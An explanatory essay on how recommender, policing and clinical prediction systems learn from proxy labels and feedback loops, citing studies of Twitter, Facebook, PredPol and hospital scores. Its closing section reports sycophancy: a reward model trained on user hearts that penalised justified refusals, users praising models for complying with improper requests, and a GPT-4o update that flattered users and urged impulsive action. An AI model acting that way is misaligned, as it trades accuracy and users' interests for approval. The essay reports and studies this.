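A typical ranking system starts by predicting how likely a user is to do various things with each post it could show. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*. The system then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

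score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

Posts with the highest scores go to the top. Suppose a user might see either a recipe or a political insult:

| | Recipe | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 12% | 5% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 4% |
| Score if a like and a reply each count 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Score if a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The recipe ranks first if a reply counts for less than about 2.3 times as much as a like, and the insult ranks first if it counts for more. The predicted probabilities are the same in both cases and could be perfectly accurate. Training produces those probabilities, but someone at the company has to decide how much a reply counts.

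Good weights also go out of date. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, give the example of Twitter starting to play videos automatically. After that, a record of someone watching a video was presumably weaker evidence that the person had wanted to watch it.

### What else a click records

People usually scan a list from top to bottom, so a click depends on where the platform put the post:

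P(click) = P(user looks at that position) × P(click | user looks)

If every user looks at the top position and 20% look at the tenth, a post that 5% of its viewers click will get 50 clicks per 1,000 visits at the top. A post that 10% of its viewers click will get only 20 in tenth place. A model trained on the raw clicks would rank the less attractive post higher. This position bias is a kind of label bias, and it can grow if the platform trains on clicks that its own earlier rankings produced, as the next section explains. Platforms can estimate how often users look at each position by shuffling the order for a small share of users, and then divide the click counts by that rate to correct for the bias.

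Even after that correction, a click does not show why someone clicked. People click out of curiosity about a headline, to check a claim they doubt, or out of habit. They also click before seeing what is behind the link, so at best the click records what they expected to find. Behaviour that takes more effort can mislead too. Milli, Belli and Hardt point out that people reply to posts that make them angry, and that Twitter users pressed the "favourite" button to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation.

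### Are clicks repurposed data?

Platforms log much of their click and viewing data to train recommenders, so that data isn't repurposed. A platform may measure watch time mainly for ranking, and it may add a button just to collect feedback. Other records first served a different purpose. People save a post on Pinterest to find it again, and they often like a friend's photo as a greeting.

Clicks also differ from hospital bills in who controls them. A hospital decides both what to charge for and how to record it, whereas a platform decides what to log but its users decide what to click, for their own reasons. The gap between label and target therefore comes less from how the platform records clicks than from how users behave. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as an algorithm that predicts clicks when the hope is to identify preferences.

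The objection matters for the remedy, because a platform that dislikes its labels can quickly add a button or a survey question, while someone who has inherited old bills cannot. It also limits what recommenders can show about reuse. If a platform designed its logs for training and they still misrepresent what users want, that supports the view that every label is a proxy, whatever its original purpose.

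### When more engagement means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of users whose preferences conflict. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and may want more, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. The model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and treats only system 2's judgement as the user's real preference.

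The user sees one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and the user moves on to the next without thinking. The paper calls p the content's moreishness. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q, and once it loses interest, it gets nothing more from the session. Until then, each item is worth v̄ to it on average. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

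System 2 is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and system 1 then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p). The expected session length T and the expected net value S are therefore

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, system 2 expects to regret the visit and the user stays away. With W set to 1, the formulas give:

| Content | p | q | v̄ | Items per session | Net value to the user |
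|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish and better | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Much more moreish and better still | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.64 | 9 | 4.2 |

In an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a service, content that holds interest for longer and content that is much more moreish would both look like successes. The first would lengthen sessions from 5 items to 10, and the second would lengthen them to 9. But the first change would double the value to users, while the second would remove most of it. If the platform kept raising only p, the moreishness of its content, sessions would lengthen until p reached 5/6, where users would watch 10 items and get no net value. Slightly beyond that,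 they would quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

Moreishness is not always harmful. In the last two rows, the content gets better as it gets more moreish, as a funnier video might, and the net value rises from 5 to 6 before falling to 4.2. Engagement is a good guide when system 1 plays no part and the platform is improving the content's quality, and it can be for a while when moreishness and quality rise together. The platform can't tell which case it is in from session lengths alone.

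In this model, the platform's only objective is its users' welfare, so advertising revenue can't be causing the problem. However, the model doesn't show how often real platforms are in the bad case. It also assumes that people correctly foresee what a visit will be worth to them, and that the reflective self is always right about what is good for the user, though someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos might dispute the second assumption.

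### Inferring value from many signals

Milli, Belli and Hardt tried to avoid choosing weights by hand. Working with Twitter, they estimated the probability that a user valued a notification, given everything the user did with it. They treated value as a latent variable, which nobody records and a model has to infer from its effects.

The method needs one behaviour, called an anchor, whose meaning is known in advance. The researchers chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. For any other behaviour b, it follows that

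P(b and not valued) = P(b and pressed) / P(pressed | b and not valued)

Suppose 1,000 people click on a notification and 7 of them press "See less often". If 2% of people who click on an unwanted notification press the button, then about 350 of the 1,000 did not want it, and about 650 did. The total number of crimes can be estimated from reported crimes in the same way.

The logs contain the 7 but not the 2%. To estimate that rate, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones, which they call a heuristic that needs care. They also had to draw a diagram of which behaviours affect which others, like the causal diagram described earlier. Their first diagram had no arrow from opening a notification to pressing "See less often", because a user can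 press the button without opening anything. The table compares some results from three days of data, all of which start from an assumed 50% chance that a user valued any given notification.

| Behaviour | Estimated chance of value, without the arrows | With the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked in the notifications tab | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video | 25% | 77% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Pressed "favourite" | 67% | 95% |
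| Lingered more than 20 seconds | 30% | 99% |

Without the arrows, a click counted as evidence that the user did not value the notification. People often opened a notification to find out what it was before dismissing it, and adding arrows to account for this raised the estimates.

The final ordering seems sensible, but that is weak evidence that the method works, because the researchers changed the diagram when the earlier numbers looked wrong. A 93% chance of value after a reply also seems high, since replies can express anger. Milli and colleagues suggest checking the estimates against user surveys but do not report doing so. The anchor can also have label bias. If some users never press "See less often" whatever they receive, the model will wrongly count the lack of a press as approval.

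### What Twitter users said they wanted

For their 2023 audit of Twitter, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users that February. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological results.

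| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors of political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. For political tweets, this behaviour conflicted with what people said they wanted. For tweets in general, people preferred the engagement ranking's choices only slightly to the latest posts, so engagement does contain some information about what they want.

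The researchers built a third timeline from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted to see more like it, and kept the top ten of about twenty. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the one ranked by engagement. But almost all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement timeline. Ranking by what people say they want might show them more of what they already believe.

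This last result may depend on the small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A larger pool might include civil posts from opponents that people would welcome. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit measured reactions to single tweets, whereas experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on polarisation.

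### Do hurried choices make a recommender more biased?

If impulsive behaviour is the problem, a system trained on quick decisions should differ more from people's considered preferences than one trained on slow decisions. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tests this for one kind of impulse, the tendency to favour people of one's own race or gender.

Participants chose four films from a list of 42, each with a recommendation from a stranger. The researchers randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested a particular race and gender, so the name carried no information about the film. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had 5 minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The researchers then trained one recommender on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for people whose choices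 were left out of the training data.

| Participants | Condition | Extra chance of choosing a film recommended by someone from the same group | Advantage of such films in the recommender's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 981 people | Unhurried | 1.4 percentage points | about 1 place |
| 981 people | Rushed | 3.1 percentage points | 2.7 places |
| 753 white men | Unhurried | 0.8 percentage points | 1.9 places |
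| 753 white men | Rushed | 0.5 percentage points | 3.3 places |

The first experiment fits the theory well. In the second, neither group of participants showed a statistically significant bias, and the rushed group's bias was if anything smaller. Yet the recommender trained on rushed choices again favoured the person's own group more. Agan and colleagues explain that a model averages over many individual choices, which makes a small bias easier to detect. But a model can also learn a chance difference in its training data and apply it to everyone, so a clear pattern in its rankings doesn't prove that the people it learned from were biased.

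A larger repeat may settle the question. In a trial registration with the same title, Agan (2025) planned two runs with 1,600 white men each. One run shortens the rushed condition to one minute. The registration lists no results. It says the smallest difference between conditions that each run can reliably detect is 2.1 percentage points. The difference in the first experiment was 1.7 points, so a run could miss a real effect of that size.

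The same researchers examined two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed learns from how people react to posts as they scroll, and People You May Know learns from whom they add as friends, which users said they decide more carefully. In video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and said how much they wanted to see the posts in their feeds. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of another race lower than those by friends of the user's own race. Own-race posts in the bottom quarter of users' preferences ranked nearly as high as other-race posts in the second quarter. The researchers detected no bias in People You May Know among the 436 users they tested. They found the same difference between the two algorithms when they studied Hindus and Muslims in India.

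The two algorithms differ in many ways besides how carefully people make the choices behind them, so the audit supports the theory but doesn't isolate the cause. The audit also fits poorly with the Twitter results, because ranking by stated preference would have shown people more from other races and religions on Facebook but showed them less from the other political side on Twitter. Milli, Carroll and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately as well as by reflex.

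### Feeds that people arrange themselves

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had young Americans build a feed instead of rating one. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them significantly more.

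In the second part, each participant arranged posts from a set of 15 for a fictional user, such as an undecided voter aged 18. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled that ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, and had more trustworthy sources near the top. Most participants said they were more satisfied with their own version.

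The study cannot show how common such a gap is, because the researchers excluded the four people who didn't have one. Participants also knew which feed they had made, and the engagement feed, unlike a real one, was not personalised. Choosing for a fictional person may reduce the temptation to look good, but it shows what people think someone else should see, which may not be what they would enjoy themselves.

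Among the exceptions, two participants deliberately copied an engagement ranking, reasoning that a company wants to keep people on its site. Two others wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which news sources were reliable, and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. Asking people what they value doesn't help much if they can't tell which posts fit those values.

### Training on survey answers

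Platforms can ask users about individual posts and train a model to predict the answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several companies had at least one such model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention (whether users kept coming back), while predictions for other survey questions did not. It also reports that no clear public evidence on this relationship was known.

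*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a survey that asked users of a large social media platform, just after a video, how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this". The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Adding the answers to a model that predicted whether someone would return the next day raised its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.86. For people with little recorded history, it rose from 0.63 to 0.70. Answers to two other questions, about whether the video was worth the user's time and whether it matched the user's interests, made no significant difference.

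Most users never answer a survey about most videos, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the answer from recorded behaviour and facts about the video. Clicks and likes were still inputs, but the survey answer replaced them as the label. The platform then moved a video up if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76%, and down if it was below 38%. The researchers aimed for 60% of the negative predictions at the lower threshold to be correct, so the system would demote many videos that users would have liked.

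They tested the change for 14 days:

| Measure | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Likes | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skipped videos | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The paper labels these figures as percentage changes in one place and percentage points in another. If they are percentage changes, the gain in sessions is about one extra session per 3,300, and the margin of error nearly includes zero. The falls in complaints are larger and more convincing, and suggest that the survey helped the platform avoid videos people disliked. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks of data cannot establish any long-term benefit to users.

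### What surveys cost

Direct feedback from users is scarce even on large platforms. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce outdated posts. User reports were too rare to give a clear result in any single arm of an A/B test, so the team rated weekly samples of posts for four weeks. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted answers so that respondents resembled all users in age, region and activity, but weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences.

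People may also give survey answers that flatter them, asking for documentaries and then watching celebrity gossip. Agan and colleagues considered this explanation for their Facebook results. They reply that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that the same kind of self-reports revealed no bias in People You May Know. This makes flattery a less likely explanation for their results, but it doesn't show that surveys are generally accurate. Someone who keeps choosing gossip may well enjoy it, so behaviour that contradicts a survey answer isn't always misleading.

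Retention is also an imperfect proxy for value. In the model of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, the reflective side of the user decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of value than a long session. But it shows only that the user expects the visit to be worth more than nothing, and a user who gets a net value of 1 returns just as one who gets 10 does. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest experiment with about 12 million users in each group, in which a new ranking signal, the chance that people would return to posts they had saved, raised clicks on those posts by roughly 1%. The system got more of the behaviour it had learned to predict, but the increase in clicks doesn't measure how much users valued those visits.

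Meta's survey question has a related weakness, because people answer it by forecasting their own behaviour. Someone who wants to use the app less but struggles to stay away could truthfully answer "very likely". The question about whether a video was worth the user's time comes closer to measuring value, but its answers did not help predict who would return the next day. A platform that chose its survey questions by how well they predict retention would drop this question, just as a health system that judged its models by cost would have rejected the label based on chronic conditions.

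## What happens when a system's decisions produce its next training data?

In a feedback loop, a deployed system's predictions change what people do, their actions change the records, and the builders retrain the system on those records. For example, a recommender decides which posts people see, and people can only click on posts they have seen. Police software and hospital alerts influence their own records in much the same way.

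The loop can widen an initial error or hide it, depending on how people respond to the predictions. If police find more crime wherever software sends them, the new records seem to confirm the forecast. If doctors save the patients a model flags, those patients seem in the new records to have been in little danger. A model retrained on either set of records can fit them very well.

### An urn model of police patrols

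Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the police version with a standard device from probability theory, an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day has three steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the district that matches its colour.
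2. The officer discovers a crime there with a probability equal to the district's crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Every record in this model is accurate, and patrols discover crime at its true rate in both districts. The only flaw is that a district without a patrol produces no records.

Suppose the districts have equal crime, but past policing left six records from A and four from B. The table shows one possible run, leaving out days when the officer found nothing.

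| Crime discovered in | Records from A | Records from B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| A | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| A | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| B | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| A | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| A | 10 | 5 | 67% |

Another run could have favoured B. Averaged across runs, A's share stays at exactly 60%, so new records don't tend to correct the old imbalance. Each run eventually settles on a share. Ensign and colleagues show that this share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts, here Beta(6, 4). In about a quarter of runs, B ends up with most of the patrols, and in about one in six, A gets more than 75%. A longer record would preserve the original imbalance more reliably. If the starting counts were 60 and 40, early luck would matter less, and A would almost always end up with between 50% and 70%.

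Unequal crime rates lead to a more extreme result. If x is A's share of the records and λ is a district's crime rate, the chance that the next record comes from A is

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

With equal numbers of records and crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, this chance is 47.6%, which is also A's share of the crime. But once A has only 47.6% of the records, it gets fewer patrols, and the chance falls to 45.2%. The decline continues, and in the long run every patrol goes to B.

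Reaching that long-run result can take a very long time. If A and B start with equal numbers of records, B's total would have to grow roughly 2,000-fold before A had half as many as B. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more, or when old records expire, as they do in PredPol's software. In a simulation with expiring records and estimates of drug use in two Oakland districts, the busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them.

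Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect true crime rates, the urn formula gives the busier Oakland district 59.9% of patrols, only about 3 percentage points too many. But when Ensign and colleagues replaced the urn with PredPol's published algorithm, runaway feedback seemed to persist even with many reports.

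### Correcting for where officers went

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. The software keeps each record with a probability equal to the other district's current share of patrols. Suppose district A gets 600 of 1,000 patrols, district B gets 400, and both have a crime rate of 10%. Officers record 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Keeping 40% of the records from A and 60% of those from B leaves 24 from each. In the simulations, discarding records this way brought each district's share of patrols close to its true share of crime. The software could instead keep every record and weight it by one divided by its district's share of patrols.

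The correction requires data on which crimes officers discovered themselves and how likely each district was to get a patrol. Every district must also have some chance of a patrol, because weighting cannot recover records that nobody made. The correction also assumes that officers are equally good at finding and recording crime everywhere. If they record 90% of the crime they could find in A and 60% in B, the corrected system would settle on sending 60% of patrols to A, even if the two districts had equal crime. The correction removes the error that the loop adds, but not label bias. The model also leaves out deterrence, which is a main reason for sending patrols.

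### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland estimates came from *To predict and serve?* (2016), in which Lum and Isaac tested PredPol's algorithm on the city's police records of drug crime from 2010 and 2011. Lum and Isaac often call these records arrests, but they also include incidents that did not lead to an arrest, as Lum explains in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*.

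Lum and Isaac compared the records with an estimate of where drug users lived. To make the estimate, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them, though estimated drug use was fairly even across the city.

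They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. This first run had no feedback, because the algorithm saw only the real police records. In a second run, they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted places and the rest widened over time.

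The simulation assumed the 20% increase, so it shows what the algorithm would do if patrols raised recorded crime by that much. It does not show whether real patrols would raise recorded crime or reduce it by deterring offenders. Critics also objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, that most drug use happens indoors, and that the feedback result does not depend on where drug use occurs. Lum is right that the second run's result does not depend on location, but the comparison between police records and drug use does.

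### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet across, to patrol when they had time. The map came at random from either a predictive policing algorithm or a human crime analyst, and officers did not know which.

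The racial make-up of arrests across the divisions did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days. But only 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days took place inside the boxes, so a difference there would hardly have shown up in the totals. The next table covers only the boxes, combining the three divisions and adjusting for North Hollywood's smaller number of algorithm days.

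| Inside the boxes | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crimes | 1,699 | 3,672 |
| Arrests | 169 | 326 |
| Arrests per 100 reported crimes | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Black share of arrests | 49% | 56% |
| Latino share of arrests | 40% | 34% |
| White share of arrests | 12% | 10% |

Arrests nearly doubled in the algorithm's boxes, but so did reported crime. The differences in racial shares of arrests were not statistically significant, but this is weak reassurance with so few arrests. After adjusting for differences between divisions, the counts imply that the Black share rose by about 6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a substantial one.

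Another limitation is that the comparison was with human analysts, whose maps may also have been biased. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were biased on both kinds of day, and that they had no data on stops and searches. The Markup (2021) describes the study as research by PredPol's founders.

A feedback loop would have been hard to detect in this trial. The algorithm learned from reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which come mostly from the public, so extra arrests did not enter its training data. Each division also switched between the two kinds of map from day to day, so any distortion in its crime records could have affected both. The result is therefore compatible with the Oakland simulation, which fed the algorithm drug crimes that police had discovered. Brantingham and colleagues warn that there may be reason for pessimism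 if forecasts rely on arrests or on crimes that police have more discretion to pursue.

### Recommendations that produce their own clicks

The position bias described earlier can create the same kind of loop. Suppose two posts each get clicks from 10% of the people who look at them. Every visitor looks at the first post, but only 20% look at the second, which is further down. For every 1,000 visits, the first post gets 100 clicks and the second gets 20. A model retrained on these counts might move the second post to a position where only 5% of visitors look. The second post then gets 5 clicks, so the ratio grows from 5:1 to 20:1 with no change in what users like.

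*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) repeatedly retrained recommenders on purchases in a simulated online shop. As this loop repeated, individual customers bought a wider range of items, but total sales generally became more concentrated on a few. This can happen if people who used to buy only cookbooks or only thrillers all start buying the same two bestsellers as well.

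The loop's strength depends on how often people follow recommendations, which researchers have to assume when they build a simulation. *EchoTrace* (2026), a simulation of recommenders based on language models, sets this rate with an adjustable parameter, α. At α = 1, all new training data comes from the system's own recommendations, while at 0.5, half comes from users' real activity. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) also lets its simulated users make some choices independently. Finding the right value for a real platform is difficult. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* cites platform restrictions, short observation periods and poor reproducibility as obstacles to experiments.

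Google Flu Trends, a deployed system that estimated flu cases from web searches, went wrong in a related way. Its estimates were too high from 2011 to 2014. According to Lum and Isaac, many people blame a change to Google's search suggestions, which began offering flu-related searches to people who did not have flu. Google's own software had altered the data, but the loop was not complete because the flu estimates did not produce the suggestions.

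### Treatment that makes patients look safe

Effective care can cause the next model to underestimate a risk. Suppose 40% of patients with certain symptoms would deteriorate without extra care, and a model correctly gives them a score of 40%. Doctors give extra care to everyone with a score above 30%, which halves the risk, so only 20% of these patients deteriorate. A model retrained on the new records gives similar patients a score of 20%. Doctors stop giving them extra care, and the rate returns to 40%.

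Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, put this in mathematical terms. The first model, ρ₀, estimates E[Y | X], but its replacement estimates

E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)]

where do(ρ₀) means that someone calculated the first model's scores and gave them to people who could act on them. Even if every model fits its data perfectly, the scores can swing between two values forever, as in the example, or settle on a value that includes the effect of treatment. If treatment removed a share of the risk equal to the score, for instance, successive scores would be 40%, 24%, 30% and 28%, and would settle near 29%. The untreated risk would still be 40%. Liley and colleagues compare this to concluding that people no longer need flu vaccines because few vaccinated people get flu.

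This problem arose when Scotland updated SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Version 4 was trained on records from 2013 to 2018, when family doctors could already see version 3 scores and act on them. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) say in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* that they cannot assess how the medical system would behave without version 3. They propose giving doctors the higher of the version 3 and version 4 scores to avoid underestimating risk, although this slightly worsens AUROC and calibration.

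If doctors' responses to a model's risk scores reduce emergency admissions, retraining the model on the later data could lower the scores. But those responses may not always reduce admissions. *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models* reports that emergency admissions increased when similar tools were introduced in South Wales. If the tools caused the increase, retraining would raise the scores.

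A prediction can also come true because doctors act on it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies a form of life support to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a group of transplant patients, so they don't receive the treatment, and they die. The retrained model then predicts a 0% chance for similar patients, even if the treatment has improved enough to save some of them.

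When a system's decisions affect the data it later receives, accuracy is a poor measure of whether the system helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients while remaining accurate after deployment, and that a decline in its ability to rank patients by risk may be a sign that it is helping them.

### Evidence from hospitals

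In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of treatment in records from King's College Hospital in London. Low haemoglobin can be a sign of dangerous but treatable bleeding, yet haemoglobin predicted death within 24 hours no better than chance. Age, which treatment cannot change, predicted it much better. Effective treatment is a plausible explanation, but the researchers had no untreated patients for comparison, and haemoglobin alone may be a weak predictor over such a short period even without treatment.

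Simulations give larger estimates of the damage from retraining. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes one that used data from 130,000 critical care admissions. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* reports that in that simulation, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, after a single retraining. The comparison held the share of deaths it caught at 90%.

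*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a direct measurement. The researchers studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. They followed up 100 consecutive alerts with surveys and chart reviews to estimate how often an alert prevented deterioration. They then simulated retraining under a range of assumptions. A prevention rate of 10% best matched what they had observed. The AUROC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, but the changes accumulated.

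Colacci and colleagues also tried removing from the training data patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since treatment might have saved them, and found that this may help. However, it could overcorrect. If 30 of 100 flagged patients deteriorate and treatment saves 10 others, the remaining 60 would have been fine anyway. Removing all 70 who did not deteriorate makes the risk for flagged patients look like 100%, when it was 40% without treatment.

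Such measurements are rare. *Validation is not enough* says that researchers still don't understand well enough how clinical models degrade in real use. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) finds little work on detecting, before deployment, whether predictions will change outcomes. It proposes a test that builders can run while they collect labels. After deployment, the most direct test would compare people whose doctors saw a score with similar people whose doctors did not. Scotland would have to withhold scores from some patients to do this, because it calculates a score every month for almost everyone in the country.

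## What happens when user feedback becomes a language model's reward?

Chatbot companies can also train each version of a model on people's reactions to the previous one. Users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add an emoji, or accept suggested code, and a company can use any of these reactions as a reward signal. One risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

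### From a reaction to a reward

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta did this with its Meta AI chatbot. Users could hold a finger on a message and pick a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Turning hearts into a reward took four steps:

1. Meta logged whether each message got a heart. About one in 1,000 did.
2. The researchers put together a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, so that the reward model would see enough of them.
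3. They trained the reward model to predict the chance of a heart from the message and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation.
4. They combined its scores with those of two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which had learned from paid annotators.

The second step inflates the scores. A message that the reward model gives a 50% chance of a heart actually has about a 0.9% chance. This does little harm, because the messages keep the same ranking. Counting every message without a heart as a failure is a bigger problem, because nearly all good messages receive none. The reward model therefore learns what leads users to send hearts, which is only part of what makes an answer good. It also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Filtering out unsafe examples barely helped, so the researchers left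 most of them in and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

In the last step, helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At the highest setting, the weights add up to 1.3, so helpfulness makes up 54% of the total instead of 70%. Adding a signal reduces the others' share of the total even if their weights stay the same.

Some developers skip the reward model and use the logged user action directly as the reward. Code editors often show a suggestion in grey, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training on such data, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A good suggestion therefore counts as rejected if the programmer spends 11 seconds checking it.

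### What users mean by a reaction

| Act | What the user is often doing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Rating an answer just after reading it | The user may not know yet whether the answer is right |
| Heart | Showing warmth or ending a chat | Cheerful farewells score well |
| Accepting code | Getting on with the work | The programmer may rewrite or delete the code later |
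| Praise in a reply | Thanking the model or urging it on | It can reward compliance with a harmful request |
| Correction in a reply | Asking for what this user needs | Other users may need something else |

Feedback records differ in how far training on them departs from their original purpose. A thumbs-up button exists to collect opinions about answers, so training on it is a fairly small step. A programmer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion wants the code, and the rating is a by-product.

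Written replies carry more information than a button press, but they need interpreting. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two collections of real conversations and found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. Users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests, and in one collection many were trying to get around its safety rules. Corrections can also be too personal to generalise. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan. They used a language model to sort such complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question.

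### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

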